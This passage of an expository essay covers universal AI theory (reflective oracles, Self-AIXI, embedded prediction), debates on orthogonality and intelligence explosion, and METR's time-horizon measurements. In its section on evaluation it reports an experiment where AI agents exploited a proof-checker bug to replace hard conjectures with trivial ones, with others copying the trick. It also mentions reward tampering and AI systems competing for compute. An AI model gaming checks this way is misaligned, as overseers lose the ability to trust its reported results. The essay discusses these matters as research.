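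Such questions can lead to a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be right. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow this, because the oracle may give any answer when the probability equals p, which is one half here.

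The oracle also handles programs that never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for every p below 0.3 and "no" for every p above 0.5, but it may switch anywhere in between. If it switches at 0.4, a program can find this point by repeatedly halving the interval, and can then treat the probabilities as 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1. Every program that queries the oracle about this one gets consistent answers.

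Leike and colleagues used these oracles to construct a class of environments that contains its own ideal agents. The class consists of every environment that a program with random bits and a reflective oracle can produce, including all computable environments and the universal mixture over the class.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose its best action. For two actions α and β, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

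(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above one half. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle breaks the tie, possibly at random. Exact ties are one of the reasons why ordinary programs cannot compute AIXI's actions even in the limit. Because the oracle resolves them, the best policy is no harder to compute than the environments, and an agent of this kind can have a correct hypothesis about a world that contains its equals.

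Leike and colleagues found a reflective oracle that is computable in the limit, meaning that an algorithm can keep revising its answers and every answer eventually settles. The original existence proof did not show how to build one. Their algorithm fills in approximate answers to the first k queries, runs the programs concerned for k steps, and checks whether the answers are consistent so far. If they are, it moves on to k + 1 queries with finer precision. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries other answers.

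### What happens when equals meet

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suitable dogmatic priors lead an agent to expect zero reward forever if it departs from a set policy. With such priors, player 1 can go on repeating heads, heads, tails while player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but both consider it too dangerous.

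Agents that use Thompson sampling do explore. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use it over the class, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1, even if the agents initially know neither the game nor that other players exist. Some versions of these agents are computable in the limit. The guarantee does not cover situations that never arise in play, because the agents cannot learn about them.

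It does not guarantee cooperation either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may settle on permanent defection, which is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's original case, in which the players know the rules. The 2016 paper had suggested that this case followed immediately but had not constructed the required class of strategies. The 2025 paper constructs it, extends reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number, and shows that the results still hold for agents that are computable in the limit. In a known repeated game, ordinary Bayesian players eventually play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium,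 without the forced exploration of Thompson sampling.

This is surprising for matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to play heads and tails at random with equal probability. A Bayesian player never needs to randomise, because some single action is always at least as good as any other. It has a reason to randomise only if both actions have exactly the same value. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this to argue that learning must fail, because exact ties almost never happen after a small random real number is added to each payoff. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class contains only games that a program with the oracle can describe, which excludes nearly all such payoffs. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties.

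The answer is mathematically sound, but it depends heavily on the oracle, which all players must share. There are many reflective oracles, and they can complete unfinished programs differently, so a shared oracle is like a convention that everyone already follows. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for players in general. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, and they consider it reasonable for an agent predicting itself.

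Reflective oracles do not protect the robot's processor. An AIXI built on them can model other machines like itself, but its own actions are still inputs to its hypotheses, and it still assumes that it will choose well at every later step.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own choices

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed, drops that assumption. It has a universal mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies, one of which may be its own. At each step it takes the action

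aₜ = argmax over a of V(h, a; ξ, ζ)

where V is the reward it expects if it takes action a after history h, the environment then behaves as ξ predicts, and its own later actions are those that ζ predicts. AIXI has a maximum at each of those later steps. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, Self-AIXI updates the weights in ζ according to how well each policy predicted its past actions.

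Self-AIXI's design resembles a common practice in machine learning. Searching through possible futures takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a model to predict the actions that the search would choose, then use the model to narrow later searches. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces the search entirely. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning is similar, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

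Catt and colleagues announced a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and has the maximum Legg-Hutter score. The proof relied on strong assumptions. Suppose that in each round the agent can either sit at a desk for a reward of 0.4 or enter a room with a lever that gives a reward of 1 and a button that gives none. AIXI enters the room and pulls the lever. If Self-AIXI's model of itself gives only a 30 percent chance that it would pull the lever, its expected reward for entering is 0.3, so it stays at the desk. If it entered, it would compare the two options and pull the lever, but it never enters, so it never learns this. With an initial estimate of 50 percent, it would enter, pull the lever and grow more confident that it will do so again.

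Catt and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that the agent's predictions about itself are sensible even in situations it does not reach. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this assumption to hold for any combination of policies and environments. They also found that the proof works only if ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues had not constructed a class of policies for which this is true, but reflective oracles provide one.

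Random exploration is one way to repair the argument, because an agent that occasionally enters the room by chance will pull the lever there and correct its view of itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves on this basis that Self-AIXI comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run, if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth.

The main agent in that paper, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It uses its record of past actions and rewards to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and it usually picks the action with the highest prediction. AIQI still faces the problem of self-reference, because its future reward depends on its own later choices. Its hypotheses must therefore include a correct prediction of its own results, and reflective oracles again provide a suitable class of hypotheses.

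### Predicting a universe that contains the agent

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so learning about one doesn't change its beliefs about the other. In November 2025 Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, including Hutter, dropped this assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents' hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. The agent predicts its percepts and its own actions, updates its beliefs on both, and chooses actions either by planning ahead or by improving step by step on its predicted behaviour.

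Joint AIXI uses a similar model, but its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to include it. Their hypothesis class contains all computable universes and universes with several of these agents, and it gives simpler universes more weight. Each agent therefore gives the true universe some weight, a property called a grain of truth, and its predictions converge to the truth. The agents can also predict each other without an infinite regress.

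The preference for simplicity gives these agents a reason to expect that others resemble them. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes 1,000 bits plus perhaps 10 more to specify that the same program is used again. Before any evidence, a universe with two copies therefore has 2^990 times the weight of any particular universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a prior of this kind, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. They also expect such similarities in practice, for instance between AI systems built from the same base model.

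This can change how an agent acts in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two similar agents play once, and each believes that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability q. With the rewards in the table above, the expected rewards are

cooperate: 0.6q

defect: 0.2q + 1 · (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. An exact copy has q = 1, and the agent then compares 0.6 with 0.2.

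This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the one with the best expected outcome given that evidence. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. Its supporters object that one agent's choice does not affect the other's. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 1 instead of 0.6, and if the other defects, it earns 0.2 instead of 0, so defecting is better either way. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of the world should use everything it knows, including the fact that similar agents tend to act alike. The dispute is much older than AIXI, and the theorems do not settle it because they show what evidential agents would do, not that they choose correctly.

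Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium to describe the results of such play. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent does the best it can given how similar the agents really are, so two copies of an agent can cooperate in a single game where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about these similarities. The main theorem is that agents with a grain of truth converge to approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium.

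That result does not guarantee cooperation. Experience corrects an agent's beliefs about the consequences of actions it takes, but not necessarily of actions it avoids. If two copies each start out believing that they are unrelated, both may always defect and never learn that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. An agent that overestimates its resemblance to another may cooperate and be exploited.

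Predicting a whole universe can also protect the robot's processor. If the robot has watched other machines overheat and then send a constant signal to their motors, one short rule about melted processors covers their behavior and its own. It can then predict that after diverting the power it would only ever go left, so it values the diversion at 1 and keeps sorting parcels. This works only if it relies on predictions of its later actions, as Self-AIXI does. If it plans as though it could freely choose them, it still expects 99 more steps of sorting after the diversion.

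Meulemans and colleagues see a connection with current AI systems built on large models that predict actions and percepts together. However, their ideal agents are far from anything that could run on a computer. The agents need both a universal prior and a reflective oracle, and even the most manageable oracles are computable only in the limit, with no bound on how long a correct answer takes. Orseau and Ring's agent is limited to the computing power its environment provides, but nobody knows how to find such an agent. The agents with reflective oracles have explicit definitions and convergence theorems, but no limit on computation. Because an agent that can already compute without limit has no use for a faster processor, Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how an AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat recursive self-improvement.

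## From the score to arguments about superintelligence (2008 to 2026)

Any machine that people build will have limited computing power, so unlike AIXI it could become more capable through better hardware or software. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, Legg (2008) considered how far such improvement might go. Most researchers avoided the subject at the time, but Legg argued that it could be studied scientifically, at least in theory, because AIXI is a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent.

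### How much room is there above human intelligence?

AIXI's score is the top of the Υ scale, but the definition does not reveal how far below it people are.

Legg expected a large gap for engineering reasons. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer in 2008 used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second and fire at most a few hundred times a second. By Legg's figures, the wires on a microchip carry signals at 300 million metres per second and cycle 4 billion times a second. Machines already lift more and fly higher than any animal, and Legg saw no reason why intelligence should be different.

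These figures mostly measure size and speed, which raise Υ only if an algorithm turns them into better choices. Legg also proved that such an algorithm cannot be both simple and very general. For any predictor, the sequence that always contradicts its forecasts has a program only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Beyond some level of generality, mathematicians cannot prove that a particular predictor is that general. Many of these problems disappear if the sequences come from programs with limited running time, so Legg suggested looking for methods that predict those sequences efficiently.

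In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked where humans are on the Υ scale. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, so it would be odd if the series stopped just above us. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but could not rule it out, because behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once one knows the person's goal.

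### One scale from human-level AI to AIXI

Genewein and colleagues put three kinds of system on a single scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. Their rough threshold for ASI is the performance of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AIXI is at the top of the scale, which real systems can approach but never reach.

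They add that their use of the Legg-Hutter score is "not literal". They use it to think about what happens as systems are judged on larger and larger classes of tasks, and they have not measured any system's score. The caution is necessary because the score might not separate AGI from ASI clearly. Medicine and engineering take so many bits to describe that superhuman skill in them adds almost nothing to Υ directly. An ASI would score much higher than an AGI only if the abilities behind that skill also helped in a great many other environments.

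AIXI is also hard to compare with a language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, whereas a finished model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. In a first game of chess, the model might win only because AIXI had never seen the rules. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare AIXI with the architecture and training algorithm that produced the model, and judge both by their average performance over a whole lifetime of learning. They accept that a large neural network may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. As the set grows to include more kinds of task, AIXI must eventually do better if it has the same training data. The theory does not determine how broad the set has to be, and it could have to be far broader than the range of tasks people care about.

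Even an agent with a very high score would be unable to answer some questions. Dominitz and Manski give the example of missing data. In July 2025 about 67 percent of households responded to the main US employment survey. Suppose that 60 percent of the people covered by those responses have a job. The share for the whole population could then be anywhere from about 40 percent, if none of the others work, to 73 percent, if they all do. Surveying more households at the same response rate would not narrow this range. AIXI would favour whichever answer had the shortest description, but that would only be an assumption about the missing people. A more capable agent might find a way to contact them, which would help by adding a different kind of data.

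### Can a highly intelligent agent have any goal?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi needs this skill as much as one whose goal is to cure diseases, and the skill does not favour either goal. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to be stupid, which will not stay intelligent for long.

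Stuart Armstrong, who then worked with Bostrom at Oxford, defended the thesis in 2013 by working out what its denial would imply. If no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal G, then even a rich and determined society could never build a machine that pursued G efficiently. The society could not organise itself to pursue G efficiently either, because it would then be such an agent itself. Armstrong found this very hard to believe for most goals. He excluded goals too complex to put into practice and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

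In AIXI, for example, one part of the formula predicts percepts and another adds up rewards. Designers could replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that counts paperclips in camera images and leave the predictions unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function. Given the same history, versions of AIXI with different utility functions would predict the world equally well.

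AIXI is incomputable, so this example does not prove that a real machine could combine any goal with great ability. The agent's utility also depends on its percepts, so it might prefer fake pictures of paperclips to real paperclips. Finally, the example leaves open which of the possible agents people are likely to build.

Υ counts only reward, so it does not treat all goals equally. The lowest-scoring agent understands its environments as well as AIXI does but tries to get as little reward as possible. In the alternation game, which rewards switching between two actions, it would work out the rule and then repeat one action forever. A brilliant paperclip maximiser that ignored its rewards would also do badly, scoring 0 on a symmetric reference machine.

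Judging each agent by its own utility function would not solve the problem, because an agent whose utility is always 1 would get a perfect score whatever it did. To call two agents with different goals equally intelligent, one has to compare how well they could achieve the same goals if they tried.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals, which is also what Legg and Hutter define. The prediction that machines will surpass people and escape their control is about human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and reject bad ones. If intelligence just means success at given goals, then by definition it doesn't depend on what those goals are.

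Müller and Cannon are right about the definition, but this does not remove the danger. A machine that could defeat people in any conflict would be dangerous whatever we called its ability. Their stronger point is that a machine might not become that capable without learning to question its goals. One possible answer is that an agent with a high enough Υ score could reason well about goals, because some computable environments reward good moral reasoning, but AIXI's formula gives the agent no way to change what it maximises as a result. Whether a real machine's moral conclusions would also leave its motives unchanged is an empirical question.

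Even if every combination of intelligence and goal is possible, some may be much more common than others. Hutter expects that in a society of competing AI systems, those that want more computing resources will tend to acquire them and spread. Eventually, most systems would share that goal, whatever their designers had chosen.

### More speed or more intelligence?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Legg cites the argument to explain why even a small chance of building such a machine would justify preparing for it.

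One popular version of the argument is about speed. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, although computers could still become enormously faster before reaching any limit.

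He also argues that an explosion in speed need not be an explosion in intelligence. In his example, a computer simulates a society of people and their surroundings. If both speed up by the same factor, the people notice only that the outside world has slowed down, while outside observers soon find the society too fast to follow. If only the people speed up, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but there is probably a limit to what anyone can learn from the same evidence. If only the surroundings speed up, the people receive more information for each decision but have less time to think about it.

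Υ also separates a program's choices from its speed. Two programs that make the same choices get the same score, even if one takes half as long, because the environment waits for each action. Many real situations change while an agent is thinking. One can model them by treating "still thinking" as an action, so that a slow chess player loses on time and the faster program does better.

The upper limit on Υ gives another reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect strategy is easy to find, and more computing power cannot improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation, so programs can only get closer to it. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. On this scale, they are levelling off. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the same programs get 10, 100 and 1,000, and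 the numbers grow without limit as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible for chess, but he adds that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which survive, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

Hutter thought that competition would push AI systems towards AIXI as far as their computing power allowed, so studying AIXI's properties might show what a society of superintelligent agents would be like. His suggested answers were informal, and at least one is doubtful. He guessed that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward, because this would lead to an early death. Ring and Orseau had argued the opposite in 2011, and Hutter himself argued the opposite with Cohen and Osborne in 2022.

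### Recursive improvement and its obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could help produce better AI systems. The most direct is to write better code or design better chips. AI systems can also produce proofs, software and other data that later systems learn from, much as human culture passes on knowledge. Finally, groups of AI systems can divide up work and specialise, then use the resources they save to support more specialists.

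Hutter considered an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if algorithms improved. But computing power has been growing along with better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective. Together these factors multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10.

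Whether this leads to an explosion depends partly on how quickly research gets harder. According to one study, keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the research, a tenfold annual increase in effective computing power would supply 18 times as many researchers in about 15 months. But they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to build chips. Shortages of training data, money and energy could also be obstacles, as could limits imposed by governments.

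A less familiar obstacle is that AI systems trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If new concepts have to come from observation and experiment, progress could be limited by how fast these can be carried out in the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis, and add that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single system could form such concepts.

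The obstacle most closely connected to Υ is evaluation. A process that improves AI systems automatically needs a test that identifies which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and many others copied the trick, though some agents tried to warn the organisers. In 2008, Legg suggested that artificial evolution could use universal intelligence to select the best candidates, starting with very simple tasks and gradually adding harder ones. Υ would be harder to cheat than a fixed list of tasks because it covers every computable environment, but nobody can calculate it, and any practical substitute will have gaps that a capable system might exploit.

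There is now some evidence about recursive improvement in practice. The research organisation METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research had probably caused most of the speed-up. But Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

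A faster pace does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better AI. If an improvement of 10 points leads to another of 8, then 6.4, and so on, the total never exceeds 50. If 10 points lead to 12 and then 14.4, the improvements keep growing until something else stops them.

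Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion after that. A doubling of speed is evidence against the view that a shortage of computers for experiments would cancel out the benefits of extra researchers almost immediately. The shortage could still do so later, and Davidson considers an explosion far from inevitable.

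### Υ and a measure in use

None of this evidence uses Υ. One reason is that Υ averages over worlds that are nearly all unlike the real one. Dominitz and Manski, who reject the extra weight for simple environments, note that simple and complex things coexist throughout the real universe, from particles to galaxies and from individuals to nations. A system could raise its Υ by getting better at toy problems while getting worse at medicine. Genewein and colleagues accept that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for building useful systems.

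Υ also leaves out how much computation an agent needs. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show how to build a modern engine. Theoretical limits can also be too loose to matter. Genewein and colleagues do not expect even a superintelligence to play provably perfect chess, but existing programs play far better than any person without searching every possible game.

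Finally, the theory contains no information about how fast real systems will improve. For that, researchers need a measure they can apply to one model after another. The best known is METR's time horizon, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains in three steps:

1. Record how long human experts take to complete each of a large set of tasks.
2. Estimate how an AI model's chance of success changes with the time a task takes a person.
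3. Find the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 percent.

If a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of three-day tasks, its time horizon is eight hours at 50 percent reliability and one hour at 80 percent reliability.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's figures for November 2026. The longest time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

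The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. For a horizon of 27 hours, this gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect how quickly they double. But if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

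Most of the tasks involve software, so the trend may not apply to other kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The two measures differ in almost every respect:

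| | Υ | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every computable environment | Mostly software tasks |
| What makes a task count for more or rank as harder | A shorter program gives more weight | A longer human working time means more difficulty |
| Unit | Expected total reward, from 0 to 1 | Hours of human work |
| Upper limit | AIXI's score | None |
| Needs human results | No | Yes |
| Available for current models | No | Yes |

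Arguments about the pace of progress depend on the unit of measurement. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay, argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so they cannot settle whether progress is speeding up. Hutter's two scales for chess have the same problem, since the same programs seem to level off on one and improve explosively on the other. Υ has a definite unit, but a gain of 0.01 could come from a slight improvement in very simple environments or a huge one in complex environments. Hours of human work are easier to interpret, although a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

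The time horizon becomes less useful as models approach and pass human ability. Kinniment and colleagues report that models already match or beat the skilled people tested on most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and warn that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure. When no person can complete a task, METR has to estimate how long it would take. Υ does not depend on human results, so in principle it could still compare systems far above human level if someone found a good enough approximation of it.
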